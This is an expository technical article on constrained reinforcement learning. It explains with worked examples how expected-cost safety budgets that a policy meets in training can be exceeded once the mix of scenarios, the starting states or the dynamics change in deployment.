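# How shifts in scenarios and initial states break expected-cost constraints in constrained reinforcement learning

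## Expected-cost budgets and the episodes they are averaged over

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes the current state (for a self-driving car, the position and speed of the car and of nearby traffic), takes an action, and receives a reward, a number that measures how well the task is going. The agent's policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. Training runs the policy through many episodes and adjusts it to increase the total reward per episode. Each episode begins in a starting state and stops when the task ends or time runs out.

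In constrained reinforcement learning, each episode has a cost as well as a reward. The cost measures whatever the designer wants to limit, such as time spent too close to another vehicle, collisions or wear on a robot's joints. The policy should earn as much reward as it can while keeping its average cost per episode within a budget. That average depends on which episodes are included, so the same policy can stay within its budget in training and exceed it on the road, where the starting positions, traffic or surface are different.

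### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard model of such a problem is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, define a CMDP by listing its parts: the possible states and actions; the transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s; a reward r and a cost c ≥ 0 for each transition; the initial-state distribution ρ, which gives the probability of starting in each state; a time limit; and the cost budget d. An episode begins with a draw from ρ, after which the policy supplies an action, the transition probabilities supply the next state, and so on to the end. If R is the sum of the rewards along the episode and C the sum of the costs, the problem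 is to find the policy that

maximizes E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d.

Many definitions multiply a cost t steps into the episode by γᵗ, with γ slightly below 1, so that later costs count less; setting γ = 1 gives the plain sum. A policy that satisfies the inequality is feasible. In Tetteh and Fleming's locomotion tasks, a simulated robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step in which it exceeds a speed limit, an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, and the budget is 25. A feasible policy may exceed the limit for up to 25 steps per episode on average. A linear program can find the best feasible policy for a small CMDP with known transition probabilities, but robots and vehicles usually need the approximate training described below.

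In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) train a humanoid robot and a small drone under safety constraints. They specify that the expectation is over the initial-state distribution, the policy and the transition probabilities. The designer chooses only one of these three for deployment, the policy. The other two come from the simulator during training and from the real world afterwards.

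### Scenarios and contexts

Let the scenario ξ stand for everything that circumstances settle before an episode and that the policy does not control: the starting state, the layout, the other agents, the friction of the floor. For a given policy, let g(ξ) be the expected total cost in scenario ξ, averaged over the randomness that remains, such as sensor noise and the policy's own random choices. If training draws its scenarios from a distribution P, the average cost over all episodes equals the average of these per-scenario costs, and the constraint becomes

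E_P[g(ξ)] ≤ d.

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build the expected-cost constraint in the same order for the simplest case, where the scenario consists only of the starting state. They first define the expected cost from each state, then average it over the initial-state distribution ρ.

Suppose a delivery robot has an expected-cost budget of 25 per episode. Its policy has an expected cost of 10 in an empty corridor and 70 in a crowded one, and 80% of training episodes use empty corridors. The expected cost over all training episodes is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 70 = 22, so the policy is feasible, even though its expected cost in the 20% of episodes with crowded corridors is nearly three times the budget.

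Scenarios can be formalized as contexts in a contextual Markov decision process, which Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015) introduced in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* with website visitors in mind. At the start of each episode, the environment picks a context, such as the visitor's age or device, which determines the transition probabilities, rewards and initial-state distribution until the episode ends. (This model is also abbreviated CMDP, so it is regularly confused with the constrained Markov decision process.) Koprulu, Simão and colleagues (2025) add costs in *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. In their contextual constrained process, each context x has its own dynamics, reward, cost function and initial-state distribution, but a single budget applies to the average cost over a target distribution of contexts. In one of their test problems,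 a maze, the context sets where the goal is and how near the agent must come to it, and some routes cross hazards that add cost.

The modeller chooses how much to include in the context. In principle, it could include every random event, even the seed of the simulator's random number generator, and g(ξ) would then be the cost of a single predetermined run. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) excludes such randomness from the context, on the grounds that nobody controls it in the real world.

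It also matters whether the policy observes the context. Koprulu and colleagues assume that it does, so their agent can drive differently in different mazes. When the context is hidden, as with a patient's metabolism or a tyre's exact grip, the policy must infer it during the episode or act the same way in every scenario that looks the same. Training in simulation complicates this, because the friction coefficient is available to the training software but usually not to the deployed robot. Even a policy that observes the context may exceed the budget in some scenarios, since the constraint applies only to the average. If crowded corridors offer much reward, training may well produce a policy that exceeds the budget there and stays under it elsewhere.

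### Lagrangian training

The most common way to train for a cost budget turns the constraint into a price. With a Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0, the policy maximizes

E[R] − λ (E[C] − d),

so that each unit of cost takes λ units off the objective. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price of constraint violation. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run a batch of episodes with the current policy.
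2. Compare their average cost with d.
3. Replace λ by λ + η × (average cost − d), or by zero if the result is negative, where η is a small step size, and improve the policy at the new price.

With an average cost of 40, a budget of 25 and a step size of η = 0.01, the Lagrange multiplier rises by 0.15. It keeps rising each round until the average cost falls below 25, and then it decreases.

Because λ adds up past violations, it reacts late. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, showed that costs and λ oscillated throughout training, and damped the oscillations by making λ also respond to the current violation and its rate of change. Training can also end with the policy over budget. Tetteh and Fleming trained policies with two Lagrangian methods on a navigation task with a budget of 25, then measured mean costs of 47 and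 48 on new layouts from the same generator, so the policies exceeded the budget even without a shift.

The training distribution enters the safety requirement in Step 2, because the algorithm has no access to E_P[g(ξ)] and uses an average over the scenarios that the simulator produced. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) documents two versions. One, based on PPO, updates λ from the mean cost of the episodes that have just finished. The other, based on TD3, draws new initial states and updates λ from the cost that a trained neural network predicts for them. In both versions, if the simulator's reset routine places one robot in ten beside an obstacle, the policy learns to meet the budget on average over episodes in which one robot in ten starts there. An engineer who rewrites that routine to speed up learning therefore also changes the safety requirement, perhaps without noticing.

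A curriculum starts training on easy tasks and moves towards the real ones, so the distribution over which expected cost is averaged changes during training. Koprulu and colleagues measure violation during training as the amount by which expected cost exceeds the budget under the current distribution of contexts. An early policy can therefore have no measured violation on easy mazes and still be far over budget on the target distribution.

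Evaluation usually uses the same distribution. In the benchmark *CRAX* (2026), a policy counts as safe when its cost, averaged over 128 evaluation episodes, is below 25. This average is a sensible estimate of E_P[g(ξ)] for the benchmark's own P.

### What can change at deployment

Q denotes the distribution of scenarios in deployment. If the per-scenario costs g(ξ) stay the same as in training, the policy's expected cost in deployment is E_Q[g(ξ)]. If its expected cost in training already equals the budget, even a small shift from P to Q can make it exceed the budget.

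A change in the initial-state distribution alters only where episodes begin, not the machine or its surroundings. For example, a warehouse robot may have started every training episode at its charging dock, but after a power cut, staff restart the robots wherever they stand, sometimes in narrow aisles. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a self-driving car that moves to a new location and therefore starts its journeys from different states.

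The mix of scenarios can change while each scenario stays the same. In highway merging, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) note in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, a short gap between cars is acceptable in slow, dense traffic and good weather, while fast traffic in bad weather calls for a longer one. A policy that merges a little too tightly in the rain may satisfy its budget in a dry summer and break it in a wet autumn, even though it drives the same way in each kind of weather. For the delivery robot above, an even split between empty and crowded corridors raises the expected cost from 22 to 40. Deployment may also include scenarios that were never sampled in training, for which nobody has measured g(ξ).

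New transition dynamics within a scenario change g itself. The car faces the same junction, traffic and starting speed, but its tyres have worn, so it takes longer to stop than it did in training. Its expected cost can exceed d even if every scenario is as frequent as in training, and reweighting the costs recorded in training will not reveal the increase.

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect in a diabetes simulator, where the policy recommends insulin doses and meals but cannot observe the patient's physiology. They trained eight algorithms on one simulated patient per group and tested them on nine others. On the training patient, seven of the eight met the limits that training was meant to secure, keeping glucose in the healthy range more than 80% of the time and a clinical risk index below 5,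 while the eighth failed. On the new patients, all seven missed both limits, and time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points. These clinical measures track the training cost but are not identical to it, so the result is strong evidence of lost safety but only indirect evidence of a breached budget. Not every policy fails in this way. In tests with unseen physical parameters, *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) found that some of the more cautious baselines kept their cost rates low but earned less reward.

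A new patient can count as a new scenario or as new dynamics, depending on which variables ξ includes. If ξ includes insulin sensitivity, the patient is a scenario that had no weight in training. If it includes only age group and type of diabetes, the patient belongs to an existing scenario whose dynamics have changed. The risk to the patient is the same either way, but the remedies differ because resampling and reweighting can only adjust for variables in ξ.

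### Averages, probabilities and single episodes

An expected-cost budget is a weaker guarantee than the word "safe" suggests, because it limits only the average cost across episodes. Tetteh and Fleming illustrate this with a policy that incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost of 10 is well within a budget of 25, but one episode in ten costs four times the budget. In their experiments, one algorithm, CPO, had a mean cost of 19 on a navigation task, while its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. The guarantee is limited in the same way for methods designed to keep policies safe throughout learning. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) requires the policy used in every training episode to satisfy the constraint, but that constraint is also on expected cost, averaged over initial states and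 noise.

A chance constraint instead limits the probability that an episode's cost exceeds the budget, Pr(C > d) ≤ δ. Mestres and colleagues use a version for collisions, which requires the robot to stay in a safe set for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ. Expected-cost and chance constraints are related, but neither can replace the other. Wachi and colleagues note that the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of unsafe steps, so a budget of 0.01 expected unsafe steps guarantees a failure probability of at most 1%. With a budget of 25 steps, the bound is greater than 1 and guarantees nothing. Conversely, a policy that costs exactly 25 in 95% of its episodes and 1,000 in the rest satisfies a chance constraint with d = 25 and δ = 0.05, but its mean cost is almost 74. Expected cost and failure probability are the same only when an episode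 costs 1 for failure and 0 otherwise, as in the experiments of *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*.

The strictest version requires every episode's cost to stay within the budget, Pr(C ≤ d) = 1, which *Saute RL* (2022) calls an almost-sure constraint. The paper's method adds the remaining budget to the state so that the policy can act more carefully as the budget runs down. When the budget is zero and costs are never negative, an expected-cost constraint is equivalent to this one, because the average can be zero only if the probability of a positive cost is zero.

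The three requirements also respond differently to a shift. A failure probability is an average over P of whether an episode fails, so it changes with the mix of scenarios, as expected cost does. A cap on every episode depends only on which episodes are possible. If it holds in training, reweighting the same scenarios cannot break it, though an unseen scenario or a worn tyre still can. Meeting such a cap can sacrifice much of the reward or be impossible. When Tetteh and Fleming applied four families of stricter constraints, including one that tracks the unspent budget, to a navigation task dense with hazards, reward collapsed towards zero before the worst tenth of episodes came within budget. On two simulated locomotion tasks, though, several methods brought the worst tenth within budget and kept their reward.

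## Calculating how a change of scenarios changes the expected cost

For a fixed policy whose per-scenario costs stay as they were in training, subtracting the training average from the deployment average gives

E_Q[g] − E_P[g] = Σ g(ξ) (Q(ξ) − P(ξ)),

where the sum runs over all scenarios (an integral replaces it for continuous quantities such as friction). Each scenario contributes its cost times the change in its frequency. The frequencies add up to 1 in both distributions, so some scenarios can gain only what others lose, and the expected cost rises when the gainers cost more than the losers.

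Suppose a delivery robot has a budget of one near-collision per trip on average. In training, 95% of trips are routine and average 0.5 near-collisions, while the other 5% are crowded and average 9. The expected cost is 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 9 = 0.925, so the policy is feasible. If a share q of deployment trips are crowded, the expected cost is 0.5 + 8.5q, which reaches the budget when q is about 5.9%. Raising the share of crowded trips from 5% to 6% is therefore enough to exceed the budget, and at 15% the expected cost is 1.775.

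### Total variation distance

The total variation distance between P and Q is the amount of probability that has to move between scenarios to turn one distribution into the other:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |Q(ξ) − P(ξ)|.

The factor of ½ is there because the sum counts every moved unit twice, once where it leaves and once where it arrives. Moving a unit of probability from the cheapest scenario to the most expensive raises the expected cost by max g − min g, and no other move raises it more. Hence

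|E_Q[g] − E_P[g]| ≤ (max g − min g) × TV(P, Q).

For the robot, the change from 5% to 15% crowded trips is a distance of 0.10, and the bound of 8.5 × 0.10 = 0.85 equals the actual increase in expected cost. The bound is exact here because probability can only move between two kinds of trip. With more kinds, it can be very loose. Suppose the routine trips are split evenly between morning trips that cost 0.45 and evening trips that cost 0.55, and the company moves all its morning deliveries to the evening. The distance is now 0.475 and the bound allows an increase of about 4, but the expected cost rises by less than 0.05 and stays within budget, even though almost half the trips have changed. If just one trip in a hundred changed from routine to crowded instead, the policy would exceed its budget.

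The largest per-scenario cost is also the hardest number in the bound to find, though a time limit caps it. In the locomotion tasks of Tetteh and Fleming, no scenario can cost more than 1,000, or one unit per step. With a mean cost of 20 and a budget of 25, that cap guarantees feasibility only up to a distance of 0.005. The guarantee covers untested scenarios, but few real deployments stay that close to their training distribution.

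Safety engineers calculate failure probabilities the same way. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) expresses a self-driving car's failure probability as a sum over types of scenario, with each type's failure probability multiplied by its frequency in operation. Together, these frequencies are called the operational profile, a term from software engineering. Testing one type of scenario thoroughly improves the estimate of its failure probability but not of its frequency, which changes whenever a city builds or digs up a road. The paper leaves open how to estimate a profile that keeps changing.

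On real roads, the mix of driving conditions can greatly affect crash rates. *Do time of day and day of week matter* compares Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers after adjusting the human crash rates to the places and hours in which the driverless fleet operates. The adjusted rates of crash involvement were 1.41 to 1.71 times those of the overall driving population. For example, a fleet may work late at night in dense city centres, while most human driving takes place by day on familiar routes (Waymo, 2026). The adjustment assumes that the crash rate for a given place and hour would stay the same if more driving took place there. Part of the night-time rate may come from differences in who drives at night, as well as from the conditions.

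If the costs of the scenarios themselves change from g to g′, the total change in expected cost has a second term, Σ Q(ξ)(g′(ξ) − g(ξ)). This term can account for the entire change, as in the diabetes experiments of Kwon and colleagues if scenarios are defined only by age group and type of diabetes.

### Why optimization uses up the margin

The robot above has 0.075 of its budget to spare, but an optimal policy usually uses its whole budget. Suppose that a policy's expected cost is below d and that another policy, whatever its expected cost, earns more reward. Before each episode, the agent could choose at random between the two, picking the second with a fixed probability. Expected reward and expected cost both change in proportion to that probability, so a small enough probability raises the reward and keeps the cost below d. The first policy is therefore not the best feasible one. A best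 feasible policy can leave budget unspent only when no policy at all earns more, in which case the constraint does not limit the reward.

For problems with finitely many states and actions, *Efficient Inference and Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Dong and Lam, 2019) describes the optimum as generally a "split" policy, which always takes the same action in each state except one, where it chooses at random between two actions. When the budget limits the reward, the probabilities of the two actions are set so that the expected cost equals the budget. Suppose that the delivery robot can also hurry through crowds, for more reward and a cost of 11 instead of 9. Hurrying on every crowded trip would raise the mean cost to 1.025, which is over the budget of 1. Hurrying on three quarters of them brings it to exactly 1, and this is the optimum if the robot has no better use for the spare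 budget. Crowded trips then cost 10.5 on average. If they make up 15% of all trips, the mean cost is 2.0, compared with 1.775 for the policy that never hurries and so left some of the budget unused.

Once the expected cost equals the budget, there are distributions arbitrarily close to P that exceed it, unless every scenario has the same cost. If costs differ, at least one scenario costs more than d. Call it ξ*, and let Q follow P with probability 1 − ε and present ξ* with probability ε. The expected cost becomes

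d + ε (g(ξ*) − d),

which is over budget for every positive ε, while the distance from P is at most ε. A small ε does produce only a small excess, and shifts towards cheap scenarios reduce the cost. How serious this is depends on whether d marks a real threshold of harm or a round number that somebody picked.

*Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2000) studied a related problem in 90 linear programs from a public collection. In one of them, PILOT4, errors of at most 0.1% in the coefficients of one constraint could produce a violation of 450% of its limit, and random errors of that size produced an average violation of 125%, according to *DAOpt* (2025). Errors this small cannot break a cost budget by that much. Such amplification requires large positive and negative terms that nearly cancel, and costs are never negative.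 If no scenario becomes more than 0.1% more frequent relative to its old frequency, the expected cost rises by at most 0.1%. The danger for a cost budget comes from rare, high-cost scenarios, whose frequency can easily triple. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski also found that solutions designed to withstand the errors gave up almost nothing in the objective, but a robot might have to give up more.

Approximate training does not always produce a policy whose expected cost equals the budget. The costs of Lagrangian methods often oscillate near the budget (*SGPC*, 2026), so many trained policies end up slightly above or below it. But in Tetteh and Fleming's experiments, a Lagrangian method finished two locomotion tasks with mean costs of 2.9 and 1.6 against a budget of 25. We can only tell whether a trained policy is near the budget by measuring its cost.

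Training with a smaller budget than the real one helps, but the policy may meet it by reducing cost on routine trips rather than crowded ones. To stay within a budget of 1 when 15% of trips are crowded, the delivery robot could keep its routine cost at 0.5 and cut its crowded cost from 9 to 3.8, which would lower its training average to about 0.67. It could reach the same training average by cutting its routine cost to 0.23 and leaving its crowded cost at 9, but its expected cost at 15% crowded trips would then be 1.54. If careful driving sacrifices less reward on routine trips than in crowds, training will favor this second policy.

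### Predicting the cost under a known mix

An engineer who knows Q can predict the deployment cost from recorded training episodes. The method, importance weighting, gives each episode the weight

w(ξ) = Q(ξ) / P(ξ),

so that scenarios count in proportion to their frequency in deployment. Averaging cost times weight over P yields E_Q[g], because multiplying by w replaces P with Q in the sum.

Suppose that the robot's training log contains 950 routine trips and 50 crowded ones, and that 15% of trips in deployment will be crowded. Each crowded trip has a weight of 0.15/0.05 = 3, and each routine trip has a weight of 0.85/0.95, or about 0.895. The weighted costs add up to 425 for the routine trips and 1,350 for the crowded ones. Dividing their sum by the 1,000 trips gives an expected cost of 1.775, as before. The engineer can therefore tell from the existing log that the policy will be over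 budget.

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because 50 trips now supply three quarters of the total. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, the number of episodes drawn directly from Q that would give an equally precise estimate. The usual approximation is N / (1 + Var(w)), where N is the number of episodes. Here the variance of the weights is about 0.21, so the effective sample size is about 826, or 83% of the 1,000 trips.

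The figure of 826 is too optimistic. *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (2026) defines the effective sample size as a ratio of variances that depends on the quantity being averaged, while the approximation uses only the weights. In *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) show how that quantity drops out of the formula, and warn that the same weights can work well for estimating one average and very badly for another. If each of the robot's trips costs exactly the average for its kind, the original definition gives an effective sample size of about 275. A fresh sample of 1,000 deployment trips would contain about 150 crowded ones, but the log has only 50.

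Since the engineer knows the share of each kind of trip, they can get a better estimate by averaging the routine and crowded trips separately, then weighting the averages 85% and 15%. This estimate no longer depends on how many crowded trips happened to be logged, but it still has the sampling error of the crowded average. Running a few hundred extra crowded trips in simulation reduces that error much faster than running more trips from P.

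Other ways of stabilizing the estimate can be unsafe. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) notes that importance weighting is unstable in small samples, and describes a method for training predictors that raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1, which makes the weights more equal. With a power of one half, the robot's predicted cost would fall from 1.775 to about 1.23. More equal weights move the prediction towards the training average, so they understate the cost when high-cost scenarios become more common.

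### Scenarios with no training episodes

Importance weighting requires that every deployment scenario had some chance of appearing in training, which *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) states among its assumptions. If P(ξ) is zero for a deployment scenario, calculating its weight would require dividing by zero, and the log contains no episodes to weight.

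Suppose that 3% of the robot's deployment trips go through a loading bay that never appeared in training, at a cost of 20 per trip, while the other trips keep their old proportions. The expected cost is 0.97 × 0.925 + 0.03 × 20, or about 1.50. Reweighting the log gives every recorded trip a weight of 0.97 and predicts 0.90, which is lower than the training average of 0.925. The only sign of the problem is that the weights average 0.97 instead of 1. Much software removes this sign by rescaling the weights to average 1, which returns the prediction to 0.925. The approximate effective sample size doesn't reveal the problem either, because it equals the full 1,000 trips when all the weights are equal.

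Even without data on the loading bay, the engineer can calculate that if 3% of trips are loading-bay trips, expected cost exceeds the budget when each one costs more than about 3.4 on average. That is well below the cost of the crowded trips the robot already makes, so the engineer has good reason to test the loading bay before deployment. Total variation distance gives a reliable limit on the increase in expected cost only if the maximum cost accounts for the new scenario. With the training range of 8.5, a distance of 0.03 gives a limit of 0.255, less than half the true increase of 0.57.

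### What the average hides without any shift

Tetteh and Fleming tested how often policies with a mean cost within budget still have episodes with far higher costs. They used Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot tasks, with a budget of 25 for every task. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes, with a new layout for each episode in the navigation tasks, and recorded the mean cost and the average cost of the ten highest-cost episodes. They first tested five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks, then compared their own method, OQ-SAC, with two Lagrangian methods on four navigation and four locomotion tasks. OQ-SAC penalizes the highest costs it predicts for an action. The table shows selected results, averaged over three training runs (five for OQ-SAC on Walker2d).

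| Task | Method | Mean cost | Mean cost of worst tenth | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 (navigation) | TRPO-Lagrangian | 47 | 110 | 25.7 |
| PointGoal1 (navigation) | CPO | 19 | 139 | 2.9 |
| PointPush1 (navigation) | SAC-Lagrangian | 8 | 76 | 0.0 |
| PointPush1 (navigation) | OQ-SAC | 20 | 204 | −0.1 |
| Ant (locomotion) | SAC-Lagrangian | 2.9 | 6.1 | 2,909 |
| Walker2d (locomotion) | OQ-SAC | 2.4 | 10.7 | 1,617 |

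In the first experiment, the worst tenth of episodes averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget, and most of the policies also exceeded the budget on the mean. Across both experiments, only the three navigation results in the table with mean costs of 8, 19 and 20 met the budget on the mean but exceeded it in the tail. Those policies earned almost no reward, so their high-cost episodes were not a trade-off for good performance. The share of episodes within budget can also mislead. In one run with two hazards, 94% of episodes were within budget, but the worst tenth averaged a cost of 116. Results on locomotion were much better, and OQ-SAC brought the worst tenth within budget in every run on three of the four tasks. Each tail figure is based on ten episodes per run and a handful of runs, so the values are rough, but most of the navigation tails are so far over budget that more precise values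 would not bring them within it.

A policy whose average cost comes mostly from a few high-cost episodes is also more vulnerable to a shift if those episodes come from particular scenarios. CPO on PointGoal1 had a mean cost of 19 and averaged 139 in its worst tenth of episodes, so the other 90% averaged about 5.7. If the worst tenth all came from one kind of layout, the policy would exceed its budget once that kind made up 14.5% of episodes instead of 10%. The policies acted deterministically in these tests, so differences between layouts probably explain much of the spread in cost, but Tetteh and Fleming did not separate them from chance events within an episode. If every layout had the same expected cost of 19 and the high-cost episodes were due to chance, changing the mix of layouts would not change the average.

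## Finding the starting distributions for which a policy stays within budget

So far the policy has stayed fixed while the mix of scenarios changed. If only the starting states change, and the transition probabilities are known, an engineer can also calculate for which starting distributions a policy stays within budget, how much reward the best policy for a new distribution would earn, and whether any policy could meet the budget under that distribution.

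### One budget shared between starts

Without a cost budget, a single policy can be optimal from every starting state, because the best action in a state depends only on the reward that can still follow, not on how often episodes begin there. Dolgov and Durfee (2006), in *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences*, call such a policy uniformly optimal and note that every ordinary Markov decision process with discounted rewards has one. Training may not find it, because a policy that is optimal for one starting distribution may act poorly in states it never visits from there (*Robust Markov Decision Processes*, 2026). An engineer can correct those actions without losing any reward, because episodes from the original starts never reach those states.

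A cost budget links the starting states, because cost incurred from one leaves less of the budget for the others. Suppose each episode lasts one step and begins at either A or B. Going fast earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1 from A or 4 from B, while going slowly earns no reward and incurs no cost. The budget allows an expected cost of 1.2 per episode. If 20% of episodes begin at B, the best policy always goes fast from A, where each unit of cost yields more reward. This adds 0.8 to the expected cost, and the remaining 0.4 is enough to go fast from B half the time. The expected reward is 0.90.

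If half the episodes begin at B, the same policy costs 1.5, which exceeds the budget of 1.2. The best policy for the new mix still always goes fast from A, but goes fast from B only 35% of the time. A policy that must meet the budget from each start can go fast from B at most 30% of the time, since 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. It stays within budget for every mix of starts, but under the first mix it earns 0.86, compared with 0.90 for the original policy.

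| Chance of going fast from B | Reward with 20% B | Cost with 20% B | Cost with 50% B | Cost with 100% B | Largest feasible share of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 1.20 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 20% |
| 35% | 0.87 | 1.08 | 1.20 | 1.40 | 50% |
| 30% | 0.86 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 100% |

*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar counterexample with two states, left and right, adapted from the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020). The choice of action matters only in the left state. In the simplest version, only the first step counts. With utilities converted to non-negative costs, staying on the left gives reward 0 and cost 1, moving right gives reward 1 and cost 2, and starting on the right gives reward 1 and cost 0. The budget is 1. If a share q ≥ 1/2 of episodes begins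 on the left, the best policy stays there with probability (2q − 1)/q, which is 2/3 when q = 3/4. At q = 0.9, staying with probability 2/3 would give an expected cost of 1.2, and the best policy stays with probability 8/9. Each optimum is unique, so no single policy is optimal for both starting distributions. The optimal policy still depends on the starting distribution when later steps count too. With γ = 1/4 and q = 7/9, the only optimal policy stays on the left half the time.

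The example also shows why an engineer cannot simply reuse the Lagrange multiplier from training. The correct multiplier is λ = 0.25 whether 20% or 50% of episodes start at B. With that multiplier, going fast from B has a net value of 1 − 0.25 × 4 = 0, the same as going slowly, so an ordinary learning algorithm with λ fixed at 0.25 could settle on going fast from B always or never. When 20% of episodes start at B, always going fast from there gives an expected cost of 1.6, and never doing so gives 0.8. Only the budget determines the right probability of going fast from B, and that probability changes with the starting distribution. Ding and colleagues use the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that a fixed multiplier can replace the constraint.

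### The linear program and its dual

The linear program for small CMDPs shows exactly where the starting distribution enters. Its unknowns are the numbers x(s, a), each of which is the expected number of times that the policy takes action a in state s during an episode, with later visits discounted by γ. Together they form the policy's occupancy measure. With costs as upper bounds, as Dolgov and Durfee write them, the program is to

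maximize Σ r(s, a) x(s, a)

subject to

Σₐ x(s, a) = ρ(s) + γ Σ p(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′) for every state s,

Σ c(s, a) x(s, a) ≤ d, and x(s, a) ≥ 0.

The first constraint requires the number of visits to a state to equal the share of episodes that begin there plus the discounted arrivals from all states. Dividing x(s, a) by the total number of visits to s gives the policy's probability of taking action a in that state. If a state has no visits, this ratio is 0/0 and the policy can take any action there. This is the case for a starting state that never occurs in training and that the policy never reaches from other starts, so the program does not limit the cost of episodes that start there.

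Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. Here the dual is to

minimize Σ ρ(s) W(s) + λd

subject to

W(s) ≥ r(s, a) − λ c(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) W(s′) for every s and a, and λ ≥ 0.

At the optimum, λ is the reward deducted for each unit of cost, and W(s) is the highest expected reward, after that deduction, for an episode starting from s. In the problem with starts A and B, λ = 0.25, W(A) = 0.75 and W(B) = 0. With 20% of episodes starting at B, the dual's value is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.90, which equals the best reward found above.

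In the dual, ρ appears only in the quantity to minimize, so W and λ still satisfy the constraints when the starting distribution changes. They may no longer be the minimum, but they still give an upper limit on it. Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, conclude that no feasible policy can earn more than

Σ ρ′(s) W(s) + λd

under a new starting distribution ρ′. An engineer can therefore bound the reward available after a shift without solving the problem again. With half the episodes at B, the bound is 0.675, exactly what the best policy earns. With none at B, it is 1.05, slightly more than the true maximum of 1.

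### Haviv's example and the budget left on arrival

In an ordinary Markov decision process, an optimal policy remains optimal from every state it can reach. Many planning algorithms rely on this property, known as Bellman's principle of optimality. In *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996), Haviv showed that the principle can fail when expected cost is constrained.

Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) work through an example in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*. From the start, the process moves with equal probability to a junction or to a region it can never leave, where it spends 20% of its time in bad states. At the junction, action a earns $10 per step, while action b earns $20 per step but leads to bad states 10% of the time. The expected share of time in bad states may not exceed 12.5%. With b, the average from the start is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15%, so the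 policy has to use a. But if the process begins at the junction, b is within the limit and earns twice as much. The best action at the junction therefore depends on where the process started, even though each action has the same consequences from there onward.

Chong and colleagues restore a form of Bellman's principle by adjusting the budget. The region accounts for 10 of the budget's 12.5 percentage points, which leaves 2.5. Half of the cases reach the junction, so the limit there is 2.5 / 0.5 = 5%, and action a is optimal under that limit.

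The same calculation explains the policies for starts A and B. When 20% of episodes start at B, the episodes from A use 0.8 of the 1.2 budget. That leaves 0.4, so episodes from B may cost 2 each on average. When 50% start at B, they may cost only 1.4 each. In general, if a fraction b of episodes start at B, their average cost may be as high as 1 + 0.2/b, so the limit is higher when B is rarer.

Chong and colleagues use a lottery as an extreme example of this. A person may be broke at most 30% of the time on average, and someone who lives sensibly and does not win is broke 20% of the time. If the chance of winning is 1%, the limit after a win is (0.30 − 0.99 × 0.20)/0.01, or 1,020% of the time, so the constraint does not restrict what a winner does. The optimal policy is to squander the winnings. Similarly, when a simulator's budget is averaged over starting states, a policy can overspend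 from a rare one and still meet the budget.

Haviv prefers to require that the limit hold in every run, not just on average. This works for the lottery, but no policy then satisfies the limit in Haviv's example, because half the runs enter the region where the agent spends 20% of its time in the bad states. Chong and colleagues would instead constrain only the outcomes that the decision controls, so the region would not count and the policy would choose b. That is reasonable if the budget is meant to judge the decision, but if it is meant to limit total harm to people, the 15% average still exceeds it.

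Haviv's example depends on regions that the process cannot leave. In continuing tasks where the process can move between all the states that matter in the long run, the starting state may have no lasting effect. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) studies such tasks and assumes that some optimal policy has the same long-run reward and cost from every starting state. This assumption suits a wireless transmitter that runs for months better than a robot whose episodes end after 1,000 steps.

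### The set of starting distributions that a policy tolerates

A fixed policy with expected cost g(s) from each starting state s is feasible for exactly those starting distributions that satisfy

Σ ρ(s) g(s) ≤ d.

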